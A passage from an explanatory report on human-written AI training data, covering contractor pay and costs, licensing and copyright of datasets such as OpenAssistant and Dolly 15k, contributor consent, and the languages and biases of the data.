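| After adding 50% for the vendor | $21 | $420 |
| After dividing by the 80% accepted | $26.25 | $525 |

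Most of these inputs are guesses, but some evidence supports the vendor's 50% markup. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's account of a Mercor financial document. The company pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a laboratory spends about $1.50 for each dollar a contractor receives.

Mercor's share of the price may grow. Its gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it forecasts 56% by 2030. If contractor pay were its only direct cost, a 56% margin would raise the price in the $26.25 example to about $40 with no increase in the contributor's pay. But Mercor attributes part of the expected margin increase to a change in what it sells, so the price of ordinary writing and grading may rise less.

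The time per task matters as much as the hourly rate. Katya, the former journalist Dzieza interviewed, spent several hours on each of her Mercor tasks. With the other assumptions unchanged, an example that takes four hours to write and gets two half-hour reviews costs $469 at $50 an hour, nearly as much as the half-hour example from someone earning $400 an hour.

The calculation also assumes that the vendor pays writers for rejected work. If the vendor doesn't, and passes on the saving, the laboratory's cost at $20 an hour falls from $26.25 to $22.50. The writers then do $2.50 worth of unpaid work for every example the laboratory accepts.

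### What remains when pay is zero?

The formula gives a cost of zero when w is zero, which is too low even for volunteers. A project still has to build, host and moderate a website, get legal help and attract people to the site. If all this costs F in total and the project accepts N examples, the cost per example is F/N.

OpenAssistant covered much of F with gifts. Volunteers wrote the software and documentation as well as the conversations, and other volunteers moderated the site. In their acknowledgements, Kilcher and colleagues thank these donors:

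| Donor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Redmond AI | Computing power to train models |
| Stability AI and Hugging Face | Computing power to run models |
| Weights & Biases | Software for managing model development |
| LAION | Legal input, and an official address for the website |
| Carlos Santana | Large-scale publicity among Spanish speakers |

They put no money value on any of this. More of the donated computing power went to the models than to collecting data, so a project that only wanted a dataset could have managed with less.

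The volunteers bore the largest cost. They completed more than 625,000 tasks, and if the average task took two to five minutes, that was 21,000 to 52,000 hours of work. At $20 an hour, this would have cost roughly $420,000 to $1 million, not counting the work of the programmers and moderators. Many volunteers enjoyed the work, so some of those hours may not have been a cost to them, but a developer repeating the project with paid staff would have to pay for that time.

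The cost per example can rise quickly when volunteers stop contributing. If OpenAssistant's running costs stayed the same while contributions fell by about four fifths, the cost per message rose about fivefold.

### What did Dolly 15k cost Databricks?

Databricks never published a total. The $30 in the title of Latent Space's interview with Conover refers to the computing bill for training a model, which was trivial next to the value of the employees' time. A rough estimate of that value depends on how long people spent on each of the 15,015 records and what an hour of their time was worth to the company. Both are assumptions here:

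| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Time per record | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Total time | 2,500 hours | 7,500 hours |
| Value of an hour | $50 | $100 |
| Value per record | $8 | $50 |
| Total value | $125,000 | $750,000 |

The figure could be higher, since an experienced software engineer can cost an employer more than $100 an hour. If 5,000 people each spent half a minute reading each of ten reminder emails from the chief executive, that would have taken another 417 hours.

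Contractors could have supplied the same number of examples for about $394,000, at $26.25 each. That price includes two reviews per example, which Databricks' employees didn't do, so using employees probably wasn't much of a bargain. It appealed because Databricks could start at once, without recruiting anyone or approving an invoice.

It is less clear whether Databricks' employees wrote during working hours, at the company's expense, or in their own time. Databricks worried about productivity, which suggests that they did at least some of the writing during working hours.

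### How much do laboratories spend?

No laboratory has published its total spending on contractors' data, so the best evidence is what vendors earn. According to 茄子, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of this, or $560 million, came from companies that develop foundation models. Contractors received roughly $410 million of the total.

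Mercor says it has reached $2 billion in "annual recurring revenue" (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). This figure is June's revenue multiplied by twelve, and that income may not continue, because projects can end within days. If the June rate and model developers' 91% share of revenue both held for a year, developers would pay Mercor about $1.8 billion.

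Total spending must be higher, because the laboratories also buy from Scale AI, Surge AI, Handshake and many smaller firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Some of that money may already be in the vendors' revenue, so adding it to Mercor's figures could count it twice.

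Chinese laboratories also buy data from domestic suppliers, often by the item. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) cites industry sources who said that a record of a user's behaviour can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a record of a complete piece of work for about 10,000 yuan ($1,500). Some buyers have begun to measure whether such purchases improve their models, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was poor.

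### What do the advertisements offer?

Advertised pay in late 2026 ranged from less than fast-food workers earn in much of the United States to more than many lawyers charge. AITraining.jobs's *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December, with a typical range of $35 to $150. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters offered $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers.

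The choice of platform makes a large difference. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares each platform's median advertised rate over the four weeks to 4 December:

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
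| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some platforms recruit in countries where wages are lower, which accounts for part of these gaps. But large gaps remain among jobs open to people in the United States. Surge AI's median for such jobs in law, medicine and finance combined was $300, and Volga Partners' was $24. The jobs may also differ in difficulty, since "finance" could mean valuing a company or checking receipts.

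The median rate across advertisements is a poor measure of the typical worker's pay, because an advertisement for one $400 lawyer counts as much as one that recruits a thousand generalists. In 2025, about 5,000 people worked on a single Mercor project for Meta, called Musen, at $21 an hour. Mercor abruptly ended the project late that year and offered work on a new one at $16. Mercor said the new project would have steadier work and higher limits on hours, but a contractor would have had to work 31% longer to earn the same.

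### What do contractors earn?

Mercor's accounts show that it paid its contractors $410 million in half a year. If about 30,000 people worked through it each week, as the company says, they earned an average of a little over $500 a week each. That would be about ten hours of work at the median rate of $50 an hour, or 25 hours at Musen's $21. According to Fortune (2026), some of Mercor's contractors work ten hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects that last weeks or months.

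Workers at the cheaper end of the industry report much lower earnings. For the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. The median respondent earned $15 an hour, and the median week had 29 paid hours. At that rate and those hours, a full year of work would pay $22,620 before tax.

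Two thirds of them also waited at their computers for tasks for at least three hours a week, and 26% waited for more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when there were no tasks. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid earns $11.76 an hour overall. Workers in the study also complained about unpaid training, which reduces the rate further.

A union campaigning on behalf of these workers is likely to hear more from people with grievances, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general, and they don't describe a physicist on $170 an hour. Still, the unpaid hours mean that any advertised rate may overstate what a worker earns per hour. A contractor who is paid $50 an hour for 20 hours, but also spends five unpaid hours waiting and three in unpaid training, makes about $36 an hour overall.

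Taxpayers and workers' families bear part of the cost. A quarter of the union's respondents relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer. The price per example excludes these costs, which can be part of why it is low.

### Cancelled projects and unexplained scores

Contractors also bear much of the risk when a laboratory changes its plans. Katya, a contractor, was saving for the first and last month's rent on an apartment when her first Mercor project stopped. She described it as "No warning, no security, nothing." Salaried employees usually still get paid the month after a project ends, but a contractor's income can fall to zero while their expenses stay the same.

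The laboratory and the vendor may find it reasonable to pay contractors only when they need them, but contractors then have to use part of their hourly rate to cover weeks without work. Someone who earns $60 an hour but finds work in only half the weeks of the year has the same income as someone with steady work at $30.

Contractors often can't tell what would keep them employed. Dzieza concludes, in the passage Longreads excerpted from his feature, that people can make decent money if they are quick and lucky, have the right expertise, and satisfy each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". The Communications Workers of America also describe unclear evaluation, and 87% of their respondents said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been trained enough to do. A contractor may lose work without learning what they did wrong, and the vendor loses the chance to get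 better data from them.

Some fear that this work will eventually eliminate jobs. In the same survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% thought it would replace their own. These are expectations and may not come true. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes similar worries about job security among the professionals whom platforms now recruit for $100 an hour or more.

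### Who likes the arrangement?

Sara Kubik, an attorney with her own practice, uses Mercor to earn money during slow months and has worked for two other AI-training companies. In The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), she calls the work rewarding and rejects the idea that AI will replace lawyers, though she is less sure about some legal assistants. Some people have told her that Mercor is a scam, but most people who ask her about it want to get work there.

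Mercor promotes the freedom to choose one's hours, and Foody says the company created "a new category of work". Even the union's critical study has a section on how much workers value flexible and accessible jobs. For someone who is caring for a relative or has a disability that makes commuting difficult, paid work at home at odd hours may be better than anything a local employer offers.

Flexibility is worth most to people who have another income. If a project disappears, Kubik still has her law practice. Katya needed the money for rent, so she had little choice about when to work.

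## Who owns the data, and who may use it?

In most countries, a person who writes an original answer owns the copyright in it from the moment of writing. Anyone who wants to publish or sell that answer as training data needs the writer's permission, unless the law makes someone else the owner.

### How rights pass from the contributor

OpenAssistant's volunteers accepted LAION's terms when they used the site. A copy of the terms survives on an installation of the software at Bancolombia, a Colombian bank. Open projects often ask contributors to license their work to the project, but LAION didn't. Its terms stated that entering text, and having the site's AI generate more text from it, did not "give rise to any works protected by copyright".

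LAION seems to have written this clause for users of a finished chatbot, since it denies them rights only in "the generated text". It doesn't suit volunteers who write their own explanations. German law governs the terms, and it gives copyright to the author of any sufficiently original text, regardless of what a website's terms state.

If a volunteer objected, LAION could argue, probably correctly, that people who submitted answers to a site for building a public dataset had implicitly allowed LAION to publish those answers. But LAION said the site's purpose was scientific and then let anyone use the data commercially, so a volunteer might have grounds to claim that the permission did not cover commercial use.

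Databricks has a stronger claim to its data. Under American law, an employer owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their jobs, and Databricks lists itself as the owner and copyright holder of Dolly 15k. It is less clear that this rule covers writing unrelated to an employee's usual work, such as a love poem by an accountant. American courts ask whether this is the kind of work the employee does for the company, whether they did it mostly during working hours, and whether they meant it to serve the employer. The chief executive's two emails a day are some evidence that employees meant to serve Databricks, but they do little to show that the writing was the kind of work those employees do. Many employment contracts assign rights more broadly, which would settle the matter, though Databricks' staff worked in 40 countries with different rules.

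Independent contractors in the United States generally keep the copyright in their writing unless they sign it away. A laboratory that buys through a vendor therefore depends on two agreements, one that assigns the rights from the contractor to the vendor and one that passes them from the vendor to the laboratory. The vendor doesn't have to pass on every right, and can sell data on condition that the buyer never publishes it. Contractors also sign confidentiality agreements, so they can't show a rubric they wrote for one client to the next.

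Copyright matters less for preference data than for instruction data. A judgement such as "A is better than B" is probably too slight for copyright to protect, although a large collection of such judgements may have some protection as a database. A laboratory that wants to keep its rankings from competitors has to rely mainly on secrecy and contracts.

### The licences of OpenAssistant's data and Dolly 15k

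OpenAssistant's data is under the Apache License 2.0, which permits commercial use, as LAION's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms. The licence file in *oasst1* (2023), the official repository for OpenAssistant's first dataset, dates from 15 April 2023. The law firm Orrick's *Frequently Asked Questions* classes Apache 2.0 as permissive, meaning that it imposes few conditions on reuse. Dolly 15k is under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 3.0 licence (CC BY-SA 3.0), which also permits commercial use but has a stricter condition for adapted versions.

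Suppose a company translates OpenAssistant's data and Dolly 15k into Welsh and publishes the translations. For OpenAssistant's data, it must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files it changed. It can then offer the translation on its own terms. For Dolly 15k, it must credit Databricks and Wikipedia's contributors, make clear that the text is a translation, and release it under the same licence, a later version of it or a compatible one. The company can still sell the Dolly translation, but any customer may give copies away. If the company only uses the translation internally, the share-alike condition doesn't require it to publish anything.

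A licence can permit more than the publisher recommends. Kilcher and colleagues advised using their models only for academic research because the models might behave unsafely, but the data's licence does not prevent a company from building a product on the data.

Some copies of Dolly 15k have the wrong licence tag. Databricks tagged its official copy as CC BY-SA 3.0, but a copy republished by a Hugging Face team has the tag "cc-by-3.0", which omits the share-alike condition. The tag on a copy on the code-sharing site DagsHub also omits it, although the text below the tag gives the right licence. A developer who searches by tag could easily miss the condition, but it still applies, because someone who copies a dataset can't grant rights that the owner withheld.

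### Why Wikipedia matters to Dolly 15k

Databricks could choose any terms for its employees' writing, but not for the passages they copied from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's contributors own those passages and had released them under CC BY-SA 3.0. Using the same licence for the whole dataset was the simplest way to comply. Databricks seems to have still been working on the licence shortly before release, since the dataset's commit history on Hugging Face includes the entry "Correcting license before release."

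The dataset card credits "Wikipedia (various pages)" and its editors collectively. The records have no field for the article's title or URL, so a user who wants to credit the people who wrote a particular passage must first search for the article it came from.

A company that wanted to avoid share-alike might ask Databricks for separate terms and delete the reference texts. Some of Wikipedia's prose might still remain as responses in the 128 records that Databricks repaired.

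In the Dolly 2.0 documentation copied on OpenI, Databricks wrote that, to its knowledge, the data contained no obscenity or "intellectual property". This can't be literally true, because the dataset has a copyright notice. Databricks probably meant that the data contained no material it lacked permission to use.

### Does share-alike reach a trained model?

Databricks released the Dolly 2.0 model under the MIT License, according to OSAI Index's *Dolly*, an entry in a catalogue that rates the openness of AI models. That license is permissive and has no share-alike condition. If a model counts as an adaptation of its training data, Databricks should have used CC BY-SA.

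A licence doesn't bind the owner who grants it, so Databricks was free to train on its employees' writing. But it didn't own the Wikipedia passages, so their licence bound it like any other user.

Databricks had been more cautious with the first Dolly. Apart from the problem with OpenAI's terms, it noted in the model's documentation that the Alpaca data had a non-commercial licence. The Stanford Alpaca team had told users that this restriction also covered models trained on the data. Databricks therefore appears to have applied a non-commercial condition on the training data to its first model, but not a share-alike condition to its second.

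Most developers have taken the second approach. LAION releases OpenAssistant's models under the licences of the pretrained models they started from, even for a model trained partly on Dolly 15k. Unlike the data's licence, the pretrained model's licence was a practical obstacle for models built on the original LLaMA. Meta's licence didn't allow LAION to distribute the complete model, so LAION could publish only files that users had to combine with Meta's weights.

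Share-alike covers adaptations, which are works based on the original, such as translations. Whether a model trained on share-alike data is an adaptation depends partly on what training leaves in its parameters. One view is that training extracts general patterns, leaving a list of numbers in which nobody could find a passage from the data. The opposing view is that models can memorise and reproduce passages, so the parameters must contain them in some encoded form.

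Courts have disagreed on whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on, because the model didn't store them. A week later, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised.

Neither ruling settles whether the share-alike condition extends to a model trained on the text. Developers may not need a licence if the law already allows them to train on it, as American companies argue under fair use. The licence's conditions would then not bind them. If a court found a Wikipedia passage inside a model, it could treat the passage as a copy without treating the whole model as an adaptation. It might then order the developer to pay damages or stop distributing the model, rather than release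 it under CC BY-SA.

### Contractors' data under different licences

Knowing who wrote a dataset isn't enough to tell who may use it. Contractors have produced data that nobody outside the laboratory can see and data that anyone can build into a product:

| Dataset | Contributors | Licence | Commercial use by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Dolly 15k | Employees | CC BY-SA 3.0 | Yes, with share-alike for adaptations |
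| InstructGPT's training data | Contractors | Unpublished | No |
| No Robots | Contractors | CC BY-NC 4.0 | No |
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference | Contractors | CC BY 4.0 | Yes, with credit |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early comparisons | Contractors | MIT | Yes |

Most contractor data stays private. In *HelpSteer2*, which presents one of Nvidia's datasets, Wang, Dong and colleagues note that the companies behind leading models don't release the data used to align them, including developers such as Meta and Mistral that let people download their models.

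No Robots is a set of 10,000 demonstrations that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, bought from a vendor in 2023. The *Dataset Card for No Robots* gives the licence as CC BY-NC 4.0, which allows people to share and adapt the data with credit but not to use it commercially. In a Hugging Face discussion thread titled *non-commercial license*, users asked for a more permissive licence. A member of the team replied that they would have liked one too, but the vendor had insisted on the restriction before allowing publication.

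The vendor also insisted on anonymity. Hugging Face had specified the mix of tasks and ruled out machine-written text, but it hadn't hired the writers itself. The vendor probably didn't want to give away something it could sell again. Its restriction hurt other users, because it led one person who had found numerous errors in the data to announce that they would discard the data instead of reporting the errors.

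In the same thread, someone asked the team member whether a model trained on No Robots would also have to be non-commercial. The team member said they were not a lawyer, but that the prevailing view was that a model's licence is independent of its data's. If that is right, the vendor's restriction protects much less than it appears to, because the data is mainly used to train models.

Nvidia, by contrast, paid for data that competitors could use. It makes most of its money from AI chips, so it may gain when other companies train more models. For its latest preference dataset, it had to clear rights in every part of a record, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, explain:

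| Part of the record | Where it came from | Why Nvidia could publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for coding and for languages other than English | ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared | CC0, a waiver of copyright |
| General and scientific prompts | WildChat-1M, a later and larger collection | ODC-BY, which requires credit |
| Responses | 17 language models | The models' licences, plus a contract with Mistral for two of them |
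| Judgements and short written reasons | More than 6,400 contractors from the vendors Scale AI and Translated | Presumably its contracts with the vendors |

The conversations also contained ChatGPT's earlier replies, which could have caused problems under OpenAI's terms, so Wang and colleagues replaced them with replies from the other models. This solved the legal problem but may have made some conversations less natural, because the user's next message was a reaction to what ChatGPT had written. A user who had complained about a mistake could now seem to be complaining about a good answer.

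The rights to the prompts are probably the least certain. Someone who uploads a collection of other people's conversations can waive only their own rights, so the CC0 label doesn't establish that every ChatGPT user in the collection agreed to waive theirs.

Even careful publishers can be confused about what they are granting. A form in the *Supplementary Materials* for HelpSteer2 asks whether there are any copyrights on the data, and the answer is "No (it is CC-BY-4.0 Licensed)". But CC BY is a copyright licence, and its requirement to give credit is binding only if somebody owns rights in the data.

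### Can contributors withdraw their work?

Kilcher and colleagues report that OpenAssistant's volunteers were "fully informed" that they were contributing to a public dataset. They could choose whether to be named in the project's list of contributors. The guidelines told them not to include personal information about other people unless it was already public.

Under its *Privacy Policy*, the Open Assistant site privately stored each user's email address or Discord ID and linked every message to that ID or a pseudonym. Children under 16 needed a parent's consent to submit personal data.

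Volunteers could withdraw consent at any time, but this wouldn't make earlier use of their data unlawful. They could also ask LAION to erase their personal data, with some exceptions, such as when erasure would seriously impair scientific research. If LAION had already made the data public, it had to take reasonable steps to tell others processing it about the request.

These rights cover personal data, such as a message that describes the writer's illness. An explanation of division by zero may not count as personal data once nobody can connect it with its author. Kilcher and colleagues separately promised to act, for instance by removing the data, if the collection had violated anyone's rights.

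Even if LAION deleted a volunteer's messages from its own repository, other people would still have them. Hugging Face's *Duplicate from OpenAssistant/oasst1* is a complete second copy under another account, and anyone who downloaded the files has a private copy. The duplicate includes the file of messages that the project had filtered out as spam, so even a message that other volunteers rejected may have become permanent. The Apache licence is irrevocable, and deleting text from a dataset doesn't change models that have already trained on it.

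Databricks invited employees to take part and told them what the data was for, but its dataset card has no procedure for withdrawing answers. An employee who asked to withdraw an answer would have to identify the record, because the published data doesn't link records to their authors.

Contractors agree to the work with less information than volunteers or employees. They know that they are training or testing an AI system, but they often don't know whose it is or what it will do. For example, a lawyer who would refuse to help build a surveillance system may have no way to tell whether a set of legal questions is for one.

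Publishing the data doesn't necessarily make consent easier to check. In the same form for HelpSteer2, the researchers answered "No" when asked whether the dataset relates to people, which let them skip the questions about whether those people had consented and could later withdraw consent. The answer makes sense if the question is about people mentioned in the text, but people also produced the ratings. The card for No Robots has headings for annotators and personal information, but both sections are empty.

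### Uploading work from past jobs

In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real work from current and previous jobs. According to eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (2026), which summarises the report, OpenAI wanted the actual files, such as spreadsheets, slides and code repositories. Each submission paired a request, such as a manager's instructions, with the work the contractor produced in response. Contractors could also submit realistic invented examples.

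According to an internal OpenAI document, the company asked contractors to upload real-world work so it could compare how well models and people perform such tasks. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says the files are for training as well as testing. The difference matters to a contractor's former employer, because a model trained on a document might later reproduce parts of it for a competitor. But in either case, a confidential file has left the employer's control before OpenAI uses it.

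OpenAI told contractors to remove or anonymise personal information, confidential data and unpublished details such as internal strategy, and directed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for advice. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told WIRED that this placed great trust in contractors to decide what was confidential, and that OpenAI was putting itself "at great risk".

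Contributors can disclose confidential information even after removing names. For example, a former analyst for a bakery chain might delete the names of the company and its customers from its pricing spreadsheet, then upload it. The file would still contain the pricing formula, which may be the most valuable secret in it. The analyst may also have signed a confidentiality agreement that covers the whole document.

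Removing names doesn't solve the ownership problem either. The rule that probably makes Databricks the owner of Dolly 15k also makes the bakery chain the owner of its analyst's spreadsheet. If the analyst signs a contract assigning the file to a vendor, the vendor gets no rights in it, because the analyst had none to assign. A contractor can avoid this problem by inventing an example, as long as they don't just copy the old file and change the numbers.

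OpenAI had also considered acquiring data from companies that had closed, which would have let it deal with whoever owned the files. According to eWeek, it dropped the idea because it wasn't sure it could remove all the personal information.

OpenAI has since become involved in a separate trade-secret dispute, which concerns people it recruited rather than contractors' uploads. Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees in July 2026. According to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*, Apple alleges a coordinated scheme to speed up OpenAI's work on consumer hardware. OpenAI filed a counterclaim in late November, accusing Apple of setting a "trap for employees", according to *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Shultz, 2026).

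Vendors have had trouble keeping their files secure, as Scale AI's leak and Mercor's breach showed. Even contractors who promise a vendor confidentiality therefore can't count on it to protect their private information.

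## Whose languages, subjects and views does the data contain?

Anyone may train a model on OpenAssistant's data, but it contains no Hindi. The volunteers chose what to write and in which language, so the data covers whatever interested them. Databricks' employees had similar freedom within their eight categories, while a laboratory that hires contractors can specify the languages and subjects it wants.

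### English, Spanish and 33 other languages

OpenAssistant's *Dataset Card for OASST1* gives the number of messages in each language of the April 2023 release:

| Language | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71,956 | 45% |
| Spanish | 43,061 | 27% |
| Russian | 9,089 | 6% |
| German | 5,279 | 3% |
| Chinese | 4,962 | 3% |
| French | 4,251 | 3% |
| Seven more languages with over 1,000 messages each | 13,514 | 8% |
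| 22 languages with under 1,000 messages each | 8,407 | 5% |

Kilcher and colleagues expected English to be the most common language because the project began among English-speaking machine-learning enthusiasts. They attributed the large amount of Spanish to publicity from prominent figures in the Spanish machine-learning community, including Carlos Santana, who runs the YouTube channel Dot CSV.

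Nobody measured how many volunteers Santana brought in, but the message counts for smaller languages are consistent with the explanation. Catalan, Basque and Galician, which are official languages in parts of Spain, together have 3,546 messages. Basque, with under a million speakers, has more messages (947) than Arabic (666), which has hundreds of millions of speakers. The data contains no Hindi or Swahili.

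Conversations in small languages were also hard to finish, because three volunteers reviewed each message and presumably had to be able to read it. One person writing alone in Slovak could not have completed a tree. The data contains 19 Slovak messages, enough for at most two trees of nine messages.

Developers can narrow the coverage further when they choose what to train on. For the model they trained on a mix of datasets, Kilcher and colleagues kept OpenAssistant conversations in 20 languages, all European. That choice dropped 18 of OpenAssistant's 35 languages, including Chinese, Thai and Japanese, which had about 15,100 messages in April.

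### Who were the volunteers?

Kilcher and colleagues state that 89.1% of their annotators identified as male and that the median age was 26, based on the Discord survey of 270 volunteers. A few respondents presumably skipped the gender question, since no whole number of people out of 270 gives 89.1%.

The respondents were not a random sample. If they had been, the true share of men would probably lie between 85% and 93%. Only a very large response bias would mean that men were not a majority of the volunteers. If men were twice as likely as everyone else to see the survey and answer it, the survey's ratio of about 8.2 men to one other person would be double the true ratio of 4.1 to one, and men would have made up 80% of the volunteers. For an even split, men would have to have been about eight times as likely to respond.

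The volunteers' ages are less certain, because Discord is most popular with young people and older volunteers may have missed the announcement. Because the survey was biased towards active volunteers, its respondents are a poor sample of all 13,500 people but perhaps a better sample of those who wrote most of the data.

A small number of those people contributed a large part of it, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that their values and interests are probably over-represented. Someone who writes 500 replies that each open with a cheerful remark gives the model 500 examples of that style. The effective number of contributors is one way to measure such concentration:

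N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here sᵢ is the share of the data that contributor i supplied. If 40 people supply equal amounts, N is 40. At Anthropic, about 20 people made 80% of the early comparisons, so N was at most about 31, however many others took part. OpenAssistant published an anonymous user ID with each message, so anyone can calculate N for its data.

A project can keep a few contributors from dominating its data by capping what it takes from each. OpenAI capped its customers' prompts at roughly 200 per organisation. OpenAssistant's published settings stopped a volunteer from holding more than eight unfinished tasks within five minutes, but they didn't limit how much one volunteer could contribute in total. Such a limit would have made the data more varied, but it would also have reduced the number of replies, which the project was already short of.

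To see what the volunteers wrote about, Kilcher and colleagues ran the English messages through a program that groups words that often occur together. It produced 33 topics, from cooking and music to quantum physics. Several are about programming, games or AI, as one might expect from the people who joined. The resulting word clouds show the range of subjects but not how many messages were about each one.

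The researchers suggested that a future project could give volunteers a random Wikipedia page to talk about. This would widen the range of questions, but the same young men would still write most of the answers.

OpenAssistant Conversations also reports that one of the project's models gave more balanced and varied answers than ChatGPT on some tests of political leaning. The paper calls these results very preliminary, and they are weak evidence of the volunteers' own politics. The model had already been trained on plenty of political writing in pretraining. Because of the two-viewpoint rule in OpenAssistant's guidelines, volunteers who all voted the same way could also still have produced balanced answers.

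### What did Databricks' employees write about?

Ghodsi told Tech Brew that the employees had many different jobs, but that most were men and there were "very few doctors, very few musicians". He acknowledged that they didn't represent the world's population, but thought their data could still suit the business uses Databricks had in mind.

The employees worked in 40 countries, but Databricks lists English as the dataset's only language. The dataset does contain a passage in Dutch about Good Friday. An employee in São Paulo could contribute knowledge of Brazil, but not example answers in Portuguese.

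The shortage of doctors probably shows up as a shortage of medical questions more than as bad medical answers, since employees mostly chose their own subjects. They had less choice about the type of task. The category labels in the corrected file of 15,011 records divide as follows, next to the closest categories among the customer prompts that OpenAI used for ranking:

| Dolly 15k category | Records | Share | Share of OpenAI's customer prompts |
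|---|---|---|---|
| Open QA | 3,742 | 24.9% | 12.4% |
| General QA | 2,191 | 14.6% | No equivalent |
| Classification | 2,136 | 14.2% | 3.5% |
| Closed QA | 1,773 | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| Brainstorming | 1,766 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Information extraction | 1,506 | 10.0% | 1.9% |
| Summarization | 1,188 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Creative writing | 709 | 4.7% | 45.6% ("generation") |

*Personalized Federated Learning for Gradient Alignment* (2026), an experiment in training models on data held in separate places, used some of these categories. Its totals for classification, closed QA and summarization are within 2% of those in the table.

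Questions and answers make up just over half of Dolly 15k but 15% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers. Almost half of the customers' prompts asked the model to write something, such as an advertisement, a story or a reply to an email. OpenAI's label for these prompts, "generation", is broader than Dolly's "creative writing", which exaggerates the difference in how much writing the two datasets contain. But an employee who sees "creative writing" is likely to think of a poem, and none of Dolly's other categories obviously covers a reply to a customer, so the dataset is short of such replies even though it is meant for businesses.

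### Who invented the airplane?

In one Dolly record, an employee asked who invented the airplane and answered Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian who flew for the first time in France in 1906. Cleanlab listed this among the dataset's factual inaccuracies and gave the correct answer as the Wright brothers, in 1903.

Cleanlab's software gave the record a trustworthiness score of 0.00075. Another record, which wrongly named Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil, scored 0.0084, about 11 times as high. The scores come from a language model's confidence in each answer, which depends on what the model learned from other people's writing. A low score can therefore mean either that the answer is wrong or that it expresses a view few of those people hold.

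Many Brazilians regard Alberto Santos-Dumont as the father of aviation. In Paris in October 1906, his airplane took off on its own wheels and flew about 60 metres in front of a crowd and official observers. The Wrights had made their first powered flights in North Carolina in December 1903, taking off from a rail with five people watching. They later used a catapult. Santos-Dumont's supporters argue that a true airplane must be able to take off unaided and that a first flight needs public proof. The Wrights' supporters point out that the brothers used no catapult in 1903 and had flown 24 miles without landing by October 1905.

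The employee's answer makes three claims, which need separate treatment:

- Santos-Dumont was Brazilian. This is true.
- He first flew in 1906. This is true of airplanes, but he had been flying airships over Paris since 1898. Taken literally, the claim is a factual error, and a date settles it.
- He invented the airplane. This depends on the dates and also on what counts as inventing an airplane.

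A good way to tell an error from a perspective is to ask whether the two sides would still disagree if they accepted the same facts. People who name Rio de Janeiro as Brazil's capital will change their answer once they learn that the capital moved to Brasília in 1960. But someone who knows all about the Wright brothers' flights can still think that wheels and witnesses matter when deciding who flew first.

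The two answers still aren't equally good. Most people who ask who invented the airplane want to know who first built one that worked, and the Wrights have a much stronger claim to that. The employee's answer is misleading because it omits them, but Cleanlab's correction removes any mention of the dispute. A better record would credit the Wrights with the first controlled, powered flight, add that many Brazilians credit Santos-Dumont, and explain why.

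It is tempting to assume that a Brazilian employee wrote the record, but the data is anonymous, so this is only a guess.

Peer review might not have settled the matter, because three American reviewers would probably have rejected an answer that three Brazilians might have approved. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote 2,969 messages in Brazilian Portuguese, and the people who reviewed them were presumably mostly Brazilian. A model trained on such data could learn to credit different inventors for the same invention, depending on the language.

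### What can a laboratory specify?

OpenAI sent its InstructGPT contractors a voluntary survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. Half identified as male and 44% as female, a far more even split than among OpenAssistant's respondents. Three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, with four people (22%) each, followed by American at 17%.

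At least 96% of the prompts these contractors worked with were in English. In its instructions for the final evaluations, OpenAI asked them to allow for users in other countries, for instance by not assuming that "football" meant American football. Written instructions can correct national assumptions like this one, but only those that the writers have noticed.

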